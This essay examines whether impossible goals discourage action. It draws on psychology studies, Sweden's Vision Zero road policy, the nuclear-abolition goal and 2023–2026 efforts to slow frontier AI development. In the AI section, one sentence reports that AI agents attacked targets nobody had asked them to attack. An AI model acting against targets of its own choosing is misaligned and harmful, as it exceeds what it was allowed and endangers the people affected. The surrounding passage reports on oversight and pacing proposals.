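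Among the experiments on ideal societies, these studies come closest to testing the effect of attainability, but they don't isolate it, because ideal and realistic futures also differ in content. In the second study, people who described an ideal future wrote more about fairness. Many of those asked for a "realistic" future described a bad one, and Panayiotou excluded them. This left 54 people in that group compared with 92 in the other, and may have removed the pessimists. Most importantly, he measured whether people approved of the system, not whether they would act to change it, and people who have lost all hope of change may disapprove of it the most.

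Research on collective action deals more directly with hope. In *Yes We Can?*, Smadar Cohen-Chen and Martijn van Zomeren (2018) found that group efficacy, a standard predictor of whether people will join a protest, predicted willingness to act only when hope was high. If someone doesn't believe that the situation can change at all, thinking that her movement is united and well organised gives her no reason to join in.

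The effects of the two beliefs therefore seem to multiply rather than add, so an advocate can't make up for a lack of hope by pointing to the size of the movement. This is good evidence that a sense of impossibility can stop people from acting together. But the hope involved is that things can change, and people can have that hope, like Galston's judge, without believing in the full ideal. An unreachable ideal would weaken a supporter's motivation only if it led her to give up on lesser changes too.

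A direct test would show participants the same vision, giving a random half credible evidence that it is achievable and the other half credible evidence that it is not. Researchers would then let them support the vision, a lesser reform, or both, at some sacrifice of time or money, and track what they did in the following weeks. None of these experiments did this for an ideal society. The lesser reform is essential to the design because people who thought the vision impossible might simply move their effort to the reform, which would not hurt the cause. If they instead did less for both than people who had never seen the vision, the vision would have done the harm that critics fear.

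## What happened when governments adopted goals they might never reach?

Most experiments on ideals and impossible targets last less than an hour, and the participants have no budgets or staff. Governments have both, and some have spent decades pursuing goals they might never reach. In 1997, the Swedish parliament decided that in the long run nobody should die or be seriously injured in road traffic. In 2009, President Barack Obama committed the United States to seeking a world without nuclear weapons. Both are utopian goals, meaning adopted policy goals that people know or widely believe to be impossible to reach in full.

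Management textbooks usually advise against goals that might never be reached. Their standard checklist, SMART, requires a goal to be specific, measurable, achievable, realistic and time-bound. Philosophers at the Royal Institute of Technology in Stockholm developed a less strict test and applied it to Swedish policy.

### When is it rational to adopt a goal?

People usually set a goal because they want to achieve it. Edvardsson and Hansson (2005), in *When is a goal rational?*, therefore ask which properties make a goal "achievement-inducing", so that setting it helps to bring about what it describes. The philosopher Erik Olsson uses their theory in a debate about whether scientists should aim at truth. Olsson (2015), in *Engel vs. Rorty on Truth*, writes the basic condition as an inequality:

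*P(reaching the goal, given that one sets it) > P(reaching the goal)*

This condition resembles the earlier test for a treaty campaign. A goal that nobody can reach fails it, because the probability of reaching the goal is zero whether or not anyone sets it. Olsson therefore revises the condition to require only that setting the goal makes people more likely to achieve part of it or get closer to it. He also points out that meeting the condition isn't enough to make a goal rational, since the goal of raising one's hand would pass easily. The condition is more useful for choosing between goals that are equally attractive in other ways.

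Edvardsson and Hansson list four properties that help a goal do its job. It should be precise, evaluable, approachable and motivating.

A goal can be precise about direction, degree and date. "Fewer people should die on the roads" gives only a direction. "Nobody should die on the roads" adds a degree, and "road deaths should fall by 5% a year from 2020 to 2030" has all three. A goal is evaluable if people can tell whether they have reached it and, when it is distant, how far they still have to go. How approachable it is depends on how close people can get to it, how certain they are to get that close and what it costs. Motivation varies in strength and duration.

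A goal's ability to guide people can conflict with its ability to inspire them. Edvardsson and Hansson imagine a sports team choosing between two goals. One is to win 12 of its 20 games by at least two goals and 3 by at least one, and never to lose by more than one. The other is to beat all opponents hands down. The first gives the players more guidance, but the second is probably more inspiring.

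Olsson thinks the extra effort a visionary goal inspires may outweigh its drawbacks. In one of his examples, the only device for detecting a dangerous pollutant sometimes gives wrong results. Someone could aim just to use the device, or aim to use it and find out correctly whether the air is safe. She would never know whether she had achieved the more ambitious goal, but it gives her a better reason to work carefully.

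The example shows that a goal can be worth having even if people can't verify that they have reached it. It doesn't show that visionary goals generally motivate people more; experiments would have to test that. Some of the research Olsson cites favours more down-to-earth goals, since people try harder when a goal is explicit and specific than when someone tells them to do their best. But a goal can be both visionary and specific, like "Nobody should die on the roads", which is also easier to remember than the sports team's list of results.

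Edvardsson and Hansson suggest that organisations can get the benefits of both by combining a motivating vision at the top with precise interim targets below. Edvardsson Björnberg (2009), the Edvardsson of the earlier paper, argues in *What Relations Can Hold Among Goals, and Why Does It Matter?* that the goals in such a system have to fit together, at least to some degree. Some conflict is hard to avoid. *Goal Rationality in Science and Technology* (Olsson, 2014) gives an example from environmental policy in which a ban on pesticides leads farmers to work the land more with machines, which increases carbon dioxide emissions.

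### Four objections to utopian goals

In *Utopian Goals*, Edvardsson Björnberg (2008) considers the objections that utopian goals are too imprecise, too far-reaching to guide action, counterproductive and morally objectionable. She cautiously defends them with counter-arguments that weaken each objection. One of her examples is Vision Zero, Sweden's road safety goal, and most of the arguments on both sides have come up in the debate about it.

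Lind and Schmidt complained in 2000 that Vision Zero was too vague for regional and local officials to relate to. The goal is clear about direction and degree, and interim targets can supply the missing date, but it was less clear who had to do what. Belin and Tillgren, who studied how Sweden tried to turn the policy into legal duties, found that it was hard to say who the responsible "system designers" were or which of their activities the law should regulate. In Norway, which adopted a similar goal, Langeland noticed that vagueness could suit everyone, because nobody had to choose between safety and other aims until the goal became concrete. The objection therefore seems right about the goal on its own, but it supports adding more precise goals under Vision Zero rather than abandoning it.

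A precise goal can still be too distant to help anyone decide what to do this year. Rosencrantz, Edvardsson and Hansson (2007) reply in *Vision Zero* that it is enough for people to be able to move closer to a goal. Political movements have long fought for freedom and equality, and it would be strange to tell them to stop because nobody can achieve either once and for all.

Vision Zero also changes practical decisions. When engineers replace the traffic lights at a crossing with a roundabout, crashes tend to increase, but fewer people die because cars are moving more slowly. An official who wanted no deaths would therefore build the roundabout, even if they might have kept the lights to reduce accidents.

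The objection that utopian goals are counterproductive has an economic and a psychological version. Rune Elvik, a Norwegian road safety researcher, argued on economic grounds in 1999 that a government that tried to eliminate road deaths at any cost could increase deaths overall. People in richer societies live longer, he reasoned, so spending that yields too little makes society poorer and leads to deaths elsewhere. Critics answer that money spent on safety is also income for the companies that do the work, and that nobody knows how a loss in national income translates into deaths. Their reply is a good reason to distrust any estimate of how many deaths road safety spending causes, but a hospital might still save more lives with the same money.

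One psychological objection to unreachable goals is that they weaken motivation. Long, who writes about safety in mining and construction, argued in 2012 that aiming for "zero harm" prepares workers to fail and makes them cynical. Sweden's experience offers some evidence on whether such goals have this effect.

One moral objection to Vision Zero is that it restricts drivers' freedom. Its defenders reply that a device that stops drunk people from starting their cars mainly protects others. They also argue that some goals lose their moral point if they allow exceptions. For example, a government could hardly aim to reduce slavery to an acceptable level. The comparison with slavery is imperfect, because a country can abolish slavery without giving up anything it ought to want, while the only certain way to prevent every road death is to stop people from driving. Calling road deaths unacceptable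 therefore doesn't settle how much a country should spend to prevent the next one.

A goal that people can't even approach is harder to defend. *Setting and Revising Goals* (Edvardsson Björnberg, 2016) argues that people who learn they can't approach a goal have a reason to reconsider it, though practical, moral and symbolic considerations may still favour keeping it. *Cautious utopias* (Baard and Edvardsson Björnberg, 2015) recommends setting goals that people believe they can achieve, even if they aren't certain, and keeping those goals open to revision.

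### How Vision Zero changed road safety

Before 1997, most road safety experts blamed drivers for crashes. Investigators traced about 95% of them to road users' mistakes, so governments relied on training, rules, penalties and safety campaigns.

The designers of Vision Zero accepted that people will always make mistakes. They looked for the cause of each death that would be easiest to change, which was usually the road or the vehicle. One of them said that human error may be involved in 95% of crashes, but 95% of the solutions lie in changing roads, streets or vehicles. Factories and hospitals had already made a similar shift, from looking for the worker who caused an accident to making mistakes less harmful.

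Sweden therefore gave ultimate responsibility for safety to the system designers, including road authorities and car manufacturers. Drivers still had to obey the rules, but if they broke them and people died as a result, the designers had to find another way to prevent such deaths.

Engineers could work backwards from what a human body can survive. In 1999, Claes Tingvall, a leading architect of the policy, and Narelle Haworth published maximum speeds on this basis. They recommended no more than 30 kilometres an hour where cars can hit pedestrians, 50 where cars can hit one another from the side, and 70 where they can collide head-on. They considered higher speeds acceptable only where the road's design rules out such crashes. A car's kinetic energy rises with the square of its speed, so a car travelling at 30 has 36% of the energy of one travelling at 50.

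An engineer who finds a busy road with a limit of 90 and no central barrier can then either lower the limit to 70 or build a barrier. Sweden built barriers on many such roads, often by turning a wide two-lane road into a narrower three-lane one with a steel cable down the middle. The side with two lanes alternates so drivers can overtake safely. Evaluations found that deaths on these roads fell by roughly three quarters. Traditional safety work had favoured wide, straight roads, which give drivers room to avoid one another but also encourage them to drive faster.

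Vehicles changed too. In a study of 3,000 Swedish drivers, 82.3% wore a seat belt in cars without a reminder, 93.0% in cars with a mild reminder, and 98.9% in cars with a full one. By 2017, 97% of Swedish public transport buses had an alcohol interlock, which keeps the engine from starting if the driver's breath contains too much alcohol.

### Did Vision Zero save lives?

The parliament used interim targets and never set a date for reaching zero. The first target was to halve deaths between 1996 and 2007.

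| Year | Deaths on Swedish roads | Interim target for that year |
|---|---|---|
| 1997 | 541 | |
| 2007 | 471 | 270 |
| 2010 | 266 | |
| 2019 | 223 | |
| 2020 | 204 | 220 |
| 2024 | about 210 | |
| 2030 | | 133 |

Sweden missed the first target by a wide margin. It then aimed for no more than 220 deaths in 2020, and met that target during the pandemic, when people travelled less. But it had already come within three deaths of the target in 2019. There has been little progress since then, and deaths would have to fall by more than a third from their 2024 level to meet the 2030 target.

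Sweden's annual road deaths fell by about 61% between 1997 and 2024, although its population grew by almost a fifth. Suicides have not been counted since 2010, which explains a small part of the fall.

It is hard to say how much of the fall is due to Vision Zero. In the 27 years before 1997, deaths had already fallen by about 59%, from around 1,300 in 1970, as Sweden made seat belts compulsory and cars and emergency care improved. Deaths fell at nearly the same rate before and after the country adopted the goal. Without Vision Zero, progress might have slowed as the easy measures ran out, but the national figures can't show this.

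Great Britain is a useful comparison because it also had about 6 road deaths per 100,000 people in 1997. It had no national Vision Zero, and for much of the period it used ordinary numerical targets that it expected to meet. By 2024, its annual deaths had fallen by about 55%, and its death rate was about 2.4 per 100,000 people, compared with 2.0 in Sweden. Both countries benefited from airbags, electronic stability control and better crash protection, which carmakers would have introduced without Sweden's goal. The 2008 financial crisis also reduced traffic in both countries, just before Sweden's steepest fall in deaths.

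The evidence for particular measures is stronger. A central barrier stops cars from colliding head-on, and deaths fell sharply on the roads where Sweden built one. Vision Zero gave officials a reason to build these barriers even where drivers' mistakes had caused the crashes. The policy therefore probably saved lives, but it can't be credited with the whole fall in road deaths since 1997.

Other research suggests that ambitious targets help, or at least do no harm. Elvik found that in the 1980s, Norwegian counties with numerical targets reduced their accident rates more than those with only qualitative ones, and counties with highly ambitious numerical targets did best. Wong and colleagues found that road deaths in 14 countries generally fell after governments set numerical targets. In both studies, the governments that set such targets may already have cared more about safety, which could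 explain the results. But if hard targets usually discouraged officials, the counties with the hardest ones would be unlikely to do best.

### Did the impossible goal discourage anyone?

Some Swedes doubted Vision Zero from the beginning. When the government asked for comments on its proposal, the county council of Jämtland and the municipality of Täby called the goal unrealistic because reaching zero would take so much money and administration. In 2005, the Swedish National Road and Transport Research Institute published interviews with 20 local politicians responsible for road safety. Most considered Vision Zero important but unrealistic. A few said it was pointless to have a vision that nobody could achieve, while others thought it was still the only morally acceptable goal.

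These interviews show that people don't always reject a goal they believe is unreachable. That matters because, in the laboratory, people put less effort into very hard goals mainly when they rejected them. Someone who thinks a single road death is one too many can accept the goal of zero without expecting to reach it. But the researchers interviewed only 20 politicians, and didn't test whether those who called the vision pointless did less for road safety.

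A 2022 review of arguments against Vision Zero concluded that nobody had shown any of the proposed ways the goal might defeat itself, including discouragement, to have an effect in practice. It added that Vision Zero's success in many countries is evidence against any strong effect of this kind.

This seems right up to a point, since Swedish officials would probably not have rebuilt so many roads if the goal had badly discouraged them. But deaths could have fallen even if the goal discouraged some people, because better cars would still have saved lives. The absence of evidence also means less when few researchers have looked for it. Two of the review's three authors had helped develop the theory of rational goals and had earlier used it to defend Vision Zero, so an independent study of officials' motivation would be valuable.

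Long's complaint concerned a different situation. A miner whose employer announces a goal of zero harm may fear that his bosses will blame him for the next injury, or may hide an injury to keep the safety record clean. In Sweden, officials aren't usually punished for missing a policy goal, and politicians often treat a failure as a reason to provide more money. An impossible goal may discourage people mainly when they are blamed or punished for missing it.

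Attainable targets have problems too. Managers in the English health service, whose targets Bevan and Hood studied, had a reason not to do too well because good results could lead to a harder target the next year. A target of zero deaths doesn't create this incentive because nobody can beat it, though interim targets might.

### Vision Zero in American cities

New York became the first American city to adopt Vision Zero in 2014. Annual road deaths fell from about 300 in 2013 to about 250 in 2024, though they rose during the pandemic. The city lowered its default speed limit and redesigned streets, but it also relied heavily on the police.

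Lee, who studied New York's immigrant delivery workers, reports that in 2017 the city confiscated 923 electric bicycles and issued nearly 1,800 criminal court summonses to their riders. He found no good evidence that these workers caused many serious injuries. Riders who missed their court date faced arrest, which is particularly dangerous for immigrants. Sweden's policy had tried to move attention away from road users who break minor rules, but New York officials used its name to focus on them.

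Los Angeles set a harder goal and did much worse. In 2015, Mayor Eric Garcetti ordered city departments to reduce road deaths by 20% by 2017 and eliminate them by 2025. The city recorded about 186 deaths in 2015, but more than 300 in each year from 2022 to 2024. Road deaths also rose across the United States after 2019, so the city's policy is not the only reason. Still, an audit published in 2025 found that departments had coordinated poorly and disagreed about how to run the programme, and that some of the people responsible for it were not committed to it.

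Los Angeles made no progress towards its impossible target of zero deaths, as critics of utopian goals might expect, but the target's impossibility was probably not the main reason. The audit described a programme that lacked full support and clear leadership, which would probably have undermined a modest target too. The city also had a much more realistic target of a 20% reduction by 2017, but by then deaths were well above the 2015 level. If the impossibility of reaching zero had been the main problem, the city should have done better on this earlier target.

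### A world without nuclear weapons

On 4 January 2007, the Wall Street Journal published an article calling for a world free of nuclear weapons. The call was surprising because the four men who wrote it had helped to run American security policy during the Cold War, when the country relied on nuclear deterrence. George Shultz and Henry Kissinger had been secretaries of state under Republican presidents, William Perry had been a Democratic secretary of defence, and Sam Nunn, also a Democrat, had chaired the Senate Armed Services Committee.

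They argued that deterrence was becoming less reliable as more states, and perhaps terrorists, acquired the means to build a bomb. Besides the final goal, they listed practical steps, which included:

- giving leaders more warning time before they had to decide whether to launch
- making large cuts in nuclear forces
- bringing the treaty that bans all nuclear tests into force
- securing stocks of weapons and nuclear material around the world
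- ending the production of material for bombs.

The article answered the motivational objection by arguing that other countries would not see the steps as fair or urgent without the vision, and that nobody would see the vision as realistic or possible without the steps. Fairness was particularly important because the United States was asking countries without nuclear weapons to accept stricter controls, and they had less reason to agree if the nuclear powers meant to keep their own weapons forever.

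A year later, Shultz and his three co-authors compared their goal to the top of a very tall mountain that nobody could yet see. They wanted countries to climb to higher ground, where the summit might become visible. Unlike Simmons's climbers, who had to work out which peak to aim for, they thought they already knew, but they expected to find the last part of the route only on the way up.

In a speech in Prague in April 2009, Obama adopted the goal of a world without nuclear weapons, and warned that he might not live to see it. A year later, the United States and Russia signed the New START treaty, which limited each country to 1,550 deployed strategic warheads and 700 deployed missiles and bombers. Both met these limits by the February 2018 deadline. The treaty also let each country inspect the other's sites up to 18 times a year. Between 2010 and 2016, Obama and other leaders held four summits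 on nuclear security, at which many countries promised to remove or protect dangerous material.

New START was the first large step towards abolition, but senators were reluctant to approve it. To win their votes, Obama promised more than 80 billion dollars over ten years for the laboratories and factories that maintain American warheads. Supporters of abolition could see this as a reasonable concession or as a sign that the government never took the goal seriously.

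Most of the other steps failed or were reversed. The United States still hasn't ratified the treaty banning nuclear tests, and Russia withdrew its ratification in 2023. In 2019, both countries left the treaty that had eliminated their land-based medium-range missiles. Russia suspended its participation in New START in 2023, after invading Ukraine. The only extension the treaty allowed ran out in February 2026, and the two countries had not agreed on a replacement. China, which these agreements never required to limit its arsenal, increased it from about 240 warheads in 2010 to about 600 in 2025.

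The Stockholm International Peace Research Institute estimated that the world had about 22,600 nuclear warheads in January 2010 and about 12,200 in January 2025. Much of this decline came from dismantling warheads that armed forces had already retired. The number available for military use has recently begun to rise. Stocks had already fallen by more than half between 1986 and 2007, before the article appeared, so the vision may have contributed little to the later decline.

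In 2017, 122 countries voted for a treaty banning nuclear weapons, and it entered into force in 2021. Many of its supporters were disappointed with the nuclear powers and had lost patience with gradual disarmament, so they demanded a complete ban. None of the nuclear-armed states has joined. The campaign therefore shows that an unlikely ideal can mobilise people, but not that it can persuade the governments that would have to carry it out.

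### Which parts of these goals led to action?

The final goal was just as distant after each success as before it, so its distance can't explain why governments carried out some parts of a policy but not others. In the nuclear case, the completed step had numerical limits, a deadline and two governments responsible for meeting them. Inspectors could check the results, and the American government had made a budget deal to get the treaty approved. Abolition had no date, no budget and no agreed way for nine nuclear powers to share the work.

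Similarly, after missing its 2007 target for reducing road deaths, Sweden began to track yearly indicators, such as how many drivers kept to the speed limit and how many kilometres of busy road had a central barrier. Officials could then find out what was going wrong without waiting for the number of deaths. Road authorities also had money to rebuild the dangerous roads they were responsible for.

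Los Angeles shows that a deadline, an interim target and a count of deaths aren't enough. It had all three, but responsibility was spread across departments that didn't cooperate well. Elvik's conditions for successful road safety targets likewise include not only monitoring but also support from top officials, enough money for cost-effective measures and incentives for every agency involved.

Three cases can't show that these features caused the action. Governments may attach money and deadlines only to what they already intend to do. The United States and Russia had negotiated limits on their weapons for decades, and New START may have been possible because it required little that either side strongly opposed. When relations between them broke down, the inspections and numerical limits didn't preserve the treaty.

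Los Angeles and Sweden also set their deadlines differently. Los Angeles promised to eliminate traffic deaths by 2025, so anyone could see that year that it had failed. Tingvall and Haworth had warned that zero was not a target to reach by a certain date, and Sweden set deadlines only for its interim targets. When Sweden missed the first of these, it could set another without giving up the goal of zero.

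## How unlikely do desirable AI policies seem, and what became of calls to slow AI down?

Sweden's parliament and President Obama had adopted the distant goals they pursued, but governments have adopted few ideals for AI, so people who work on AI policy can only guess how likely each one is. In 2024, researchers asked European experts which AI policies they wanted and which they expected, and the two sets of answers differed greatly.

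### What experts want and what they expect

Ojanen, Anttila and colleagues (2025) used a Policy Delphi in *Governing rapid technological change*. This method questions experts anonymously over several rounds to find out where they disagree and why, whereas an ordinary Delphi survey usually aims to bring them closer to agreement.

The researchers invited 203 people from universities, think tanks, industry and EU institutions. In April and May 2024, 22 of them answered a first questionnaire, and 19 people answered a second one soon afterwards. Twelve answered both, so the panel had 29 members, only three of them from industry. The second questionnaire asked different questions, so nobody revised an earlier estimate.

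In the first round, the experts rated the likelihood and desirability of statements about the future, each on a scale from 1 (lowest) to 5 (highest). One statement was that robust global AI governance would exist by the end of the decade, through treaties or bodies such as the United Nations. Of the 21 experts who rated its desirability, 18 (86%) called it desirable or very desirable, but only 6 of the 22 who rated its likelihood (27%) called it likely or very likely. Ojanen and colleagues call this difference the desirability-probability gap.

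Citizen participation produced a gap of nearly the same size. The table gives the panel's average ratings for six outcomes:

| Outcome | Desirability | Probability | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Robust global AI governance by the end of the decade | 4.38 | 2.91 | 1.47 |
| New citizen panels or similar bodies for AI in the EU | 4.14 | 2.82 | 1.32 |
| Public and open-source systems at the core of the EU's approach | 3.95 | 3.09 | 0.86 |
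| A powerful European AI Office within five years | 3.91 | 3.23 | 0.68 |
| EU AI Act's risk-based approach keeps up with AI | 3.70 | 3.10 | 0.60 |
| Severe restriction of larger models for safety reasons | 3.33 | 2.68 | 0.65 |

The experts clearly wanted global governance more than they expected it. But the figures don't support the stronger claim by Ojanen and colleagues that the most desirable policies are among the least likely. The average probability ratings are all between 2.7 and 3.2, close to the neutral midpoint, and with a panel of about 22 people, differences this small could easily be due to chance. The gap between desirability and probability is widest for global governance mainly because the experts wanted it so much. The outcome they thought least likely, severe restriction of larger models, was also the one they wanted least.

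Opinion on that restriction helps in judging later calls to slow AI down. Only two of the 22 experts (9%) called it likely in the next few years, though the published average implies that one more called it very likely. Ten of 21 considered it desirable. Some of the other 11 thought concern about safety distracted attention from the power of a few large companies.

Ojanen and colleagues suggest that talk of an AI race contributes to the gap, because governments may rule out a good policy if it could make them lose. That is plausible, but they didn't test it. They also sometimes describe the policies as less feasible, although the questionnaire asked only how likely they were. An expert who thought governments could sign a treaty but wouldn't would have given the same answer as one who thought no treaty could work.

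The survey didn't measure whether people's beliefs affected what they worked on, so it offers only hints. When the experts ranked five priorities for AI governance, citizen participation came last, and the researchers think this may be because the experts doubted it was feasible. If so, some experts gave a policy they wanted a lower priority because it seemed unattainable, much as the motivational objection predicts. But the average ranks were close together, so this is weak evidence.

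In another answer, however, ten of the 22 experts named the lack of global or intergovernmental bodies as one of the three most important gaps to address this decade. Only six had called robust global governance likely, so at least four of the ten prioritized the problem without calling a solution likely. But naming a priority in a questionnaire takes little effort, so it is only weak evidence that they would act on it.

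### The first calls for a pause

Calls for a coordinated slowdown of AI development provide a longer record of how people treat a proposal that seems out of reach. In March 2023, a week after OpenAI released GPT-4, the Future of Life Institute published an open letter asking all AI laboratories to stop training systems more powerful than GPT-4 for at least six months. The letter called for the pause to be public and verifiable, and for governments to impose it if the laboratories didn't quickly agree. More than 30,000 people eventually signed, including the computer scientists Yoshua Bengio and Stuart Russell.

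Many critics said calls to slow AI down were unrealistic. The computer scientist Andrew Ng wrote that there was no realistic way to stop every team unless governments stepped in, which he thought would be terrible policy. Bill Gates raised a broader doubt about cooperation, telling Reuters that he didn't understand who could stop, or whether every country would agree to stop.

No leading developer announced a six-month pause. Elon Musk, who had signed the letter, launched his own AI company a few months later.

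After this failure the institute asked for more. In October 2025 it published a statement calling for a prohibition on developing superintelligence until there was broad scientific consensus that it could be done safely and strong public support for doing it. Rost (2026) reports in *Cognitive Comparability and the Limits of Governance* that the statement had over 133,000 signatories and that the House of Lords debated a moratorium on superintelligence in early 2026.

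The more demanding proposal attracted about four times as many signatures as the six-month pause, which would be surprising if calling a goal unrealistic usually drove supporters away. But AI had become far better known in the meantime, and signing a statement takes a minute, so the number of signatures shows little about how many people would give years to a cause.

### The companies take up the idea

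In July 2026, employees of AI companies published an open letter called "Pacing the Frontier". In September, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, used the phrase for his own plan and linked it to the letter's website. In *We Must Pace the Frontier* (2026), he argued that companies had to improve AI's capabilities more slowly so that safety work could keep up.

He proposed three steps, which companies and governments needn't take strictly in order:

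- Each leading company gives independent evaluators the kind of access its employees have, so that they can check whether it keeps its safety commitments.
- Companies in democratic countries agree on safety standards and on limits to the rate of unchecked progress, with help from their governments where the law makes such agreements difficult.
- Democratic governments seek agreement with authoritarian ones, as far as they can verify that everyone complies.

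Anthropic committed only to the first of these. Amodei also stressed that pacing does not mean ceasing to train models.

His rivals answered within hours. *AI's most powerful CEOs hit the brakes* (Berkowitz, 2026) reported that the four biggest laboratories endorsed a slower pace on a single Saturday. Sam Altman of OpenAI agreed and promised to admit evaluators too, while Musk posted "Dario is right". Outlook India's *Why AI's Frontier Leaders Are Warning About The Race They Started* points out that neither man endorsed the whole plan. Musk soon added that research was unlikely to slow, although companies could hold back what they had developed, according to Outlook India's *Anthropic CEO Calls For AI Industry To Slow Down, Proposes Three-Step Plan*. Under Musk's version, a company could keep building more capable systems as fast as before.

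The two governments whose cooperation mattered most were less willing. Trump refused to slow AI down, making the remark about winning that suggested a prisoner's dilemma. *Everyone in AI wants to be stopped, so why is nobody stopping* (2026) reported that his science adviser told the laboratories they were free to stop if they thought their products were dangerous. China's state-run Global Times called Amodei's plan an attempt to hold back Chinese AI, according to Alberto in *The AI Industry Has Finally Discovered the Hardest Test*. Amodei wants the United States to keep its export controls while it seeks Chinese cooperation, which Chinese critics can cite as evidence for that charge.

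Later that month, after a meeting between Trump and Xi Jinping, the US and Chinese governments announced talks on advanced AI and a channel for reporting incidents. On 29 September, Trump and the heads of six companies, including Anthropic, OpenAI and Google, signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, a voluntary agreement on internal controls and outside auditors.

### From endorsement to action

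The science adviser's answer overlooks a legal problem with stopping together. A company is free to stop alone, but rivals who agree to slow down jointly may be breaking antitrust law. OpenAI asked members of Congress whether a joint slowdown would be legal, according to *OpenAI 和 Anthropic 提议放缓人工智能的发展*, an overview in the Chinese edition of the Ukrainian news site UA.News. The government was therefore telling companies to do separately what they said they could only safely do together, without offering to change the law.

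Two companies nonetheless took some action alone. NDTV Profit reported in *Sam Altman Raises AI Superintelligence Control Question* (2026) that OpenAI paused the training and evaluation of its most capable models in September, at what the company called a "real competitive cost". On 30 November, Amodei announced in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (2026) that Anthropic had delayed pretraining its next model by at least six weeks, from November to January. Pretraining is the first and most expensive stage of building a model.

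A six-week delay at one company is much smaller than a six-month pause at all of them. Amodei considers the delay substantial because American companies are rarely more than a few months apart, according to a passage quoted in *Amodei Declares That Pretraining Is Paused For Six Weeks* (StanislavKrym, 2026). Anthropic also moved dozens of engineers from improving model capabilities to safety and security, and was moving more than 100 other employees, according to *OpenAI and Anthropic Call for a Slowdown in AI Development* (UA.News, 2026). Smaller research projects continued, which will make up for part of the delay.

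Anthropic's faster pace could also more than make up for the delay. METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, had examined the company's internal data a few weeks earlier. It estimated that Anthropic was improving its models' ability to do well-specified tasks about twice as fast as a year before, as the Associated Press reported in WPXI's *Anthropic delays the training of its latest AI model over safety concerns*. At that rate, even if Anthropic had stopped all development for six weeks, it could have made as much progress in the other 46 weeks of the year as it used to make in about 92.

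Outsiders can't easily check even this much. *Same Song, New Ticker*, written by an engineer for Tech Trenches, notes that nobody outside the company saw the original date or will see the new one, and that Anthropic alone decides when its safety work is good enough to resume. It accepts that the company moved something, because Anthropic had already described the delay in its share prospectus, where a false statement carries legal risk. But the prospectus listed the delay as a risk to investors, a month before Amodei presented it as a safety measure. New models also kept coming out, including two in November.

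| Date | Event | What it required |
|---|---|---|
| March 2023 | Open letter for a six-month pause | Nothing |
| October 2025 | Statement for a ban on superintelligence | Nothing |
| September 2026 | Heads of leading laboratories back a slower pace | Nothing, though two companies promised to admit evaluators |
| September 2026 | OpenAI pauses training of its most capable models | A pause that OpenAI could end |
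| September 2026 | United States and China agree to talks and an incident channel | Contact between governments, but no limit on development |
| September 2026 | White House accord | Voluntary controls and audits |
| November 2026 | Anthropic delays training | A delay that Anthropic could end |
| November 2026 | Amodei outlines a law on the pace of AI | Nothing unless Congress passes one |

By early December 2026, people with power over AI had endorsed a slowdown, and two companies said they had slowed part of their work, but no binding rule required anyone to slow down. The accord didn't commit its signatories to the view that a slowdown was needed. Nvidia signed it, though its chief executive, Jensen Huang, disagrees that the industry needs to slow down.

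Amodei says that only a law can make every company comply. The law he outlines would require companies to assess risks, submit to tests and admit evaluators. It would also prevent AI systems from improving themselves without human involvement, and block the training or release of models above certain capability levels until safeguards had caught up. As an early version of this, he suggests that companies wait 60 to 90 days before using a much stronger new model to improve the next one. Anthropic has adopted a 14-day wait for itself, with an exemption for safety work.

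On the same day, OpenAI published *People must remain in control of the future*, which calls for limits on how capable superintelligence becomes relative to people. The company would loosen these limits as safety methods improved, but says it would rather never build superintelligence than give up human control. This comes closer than anything in Amodei's plan to the prohibition that the Future of Life Institute had asked for a year before. But the UA.News overview notes that OpenAI didn't say what role governments should play or what would happen to a company that exceeded the limits. OpenAI also proposed measuring models' intelligence by how well they predict text, though its chief scientist admitted that laboratories calculate this differently, which makes their results hard to compare.

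That autumn the Democrats, several of whose leading members had warned about unchecked AI, won the midterm elections decisively. NDTV's *Could AI Development Finally Slow Down After Blue Sweep?* (2026) reported that shares in Nvidia fell 9.3% on fears that politicians would restrict data centres. Some investors evidently now thought a slowdown likely enough to affect prices. But Alexandria Ocasio-Cortez's bill to pause data centre construction, introduced in June, was still in committee. One banker told NDTV that data centres already under construction would keep AI on course until 2028 in any case.

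### Why did the companies change their position?

Campaigners had asked for a slowdown for more than three years before the heads of the leading laboratories agreed to one in September 2026, so advocacy alone can't explain the timing. It may still have made them more willing to agree. Amodei took the name of his plan from a letter by employees, and a few days before he published it, the researcher Jacob Coxon had resigned from Anthropic and accused the leading companies of gambling with people's lives. A company that depends on a few hundred scarce researchers has reason to listen when they object. But nobody has shown that these researchers would have stayed silent without the 2023 letter.

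Amodei's explanation is that the facts changed. Since about the summer of 2026, he writes, AI systems have helped build their successors, and progress has become drastically faster. METR's estimate gives this some independent support. His other reason was that AI agents had recently attacked targets nobody had asked them to attack.

The timing fits both reasons, which also help explain why he rejected a pause in 2023. He thought then that the models were too weak to teach researchers much about the dangers of stronger ones, so the extra time would have been of little use. Unlike the objections of Ng and Gates, his objection in the passage was that a pause had little point yet, not that it was out of reach, and better models can remove that kind of objection.

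However, faster progress and accidents don't lead everyone to want a slowdown. Faster progress also makes the prize for winning look larger and closer, as Trump concluded. A company worried about accidents could tighten its security and keep the same pace. Amodei chose to slow down, perhaps because others had already made that proposal familiar.

Many critics point to the companies' interests instead. Karpf (2026), in *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, grants that Amodei's concern may be genuine, but notes that his company was winning the race and preparing to sell shares to the public. A slower race tends to suit whoever is ahead. It also saves money, since all the companies could keep more of what they earn if every one of them trained new models less often. The Hungarian business newspaper Világgazdaság reports in *Fordulóponthoz érkezett a mesterséges intelligencia?* (2026) that Anthropic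 spent 8.9 billion dollars on computing in the first half of 2026, only 27% of it on serving paying customers. The other 6.5 billion went on training, research and free users, among other things.

This account predicts fairly well who took which side. Nvidia sells the chips that companies train models on, so it would lose orders in a slowdown, and Huang opposes one. Interests also seem to explain well why the leading companies chose such a mild version. They explain OpenAI's decision to pause alone less well, if pausing hurt the company as much as it says, because a company that slows down by itself loses ground to its rivals.

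Anthropic's shares rose by about 16% on the day Amodei announced the delay, but the company also joined a major share index that day, which forced some funds to buy its shares. The rise therefore doesn't show whether investors expected to profit from the delay.

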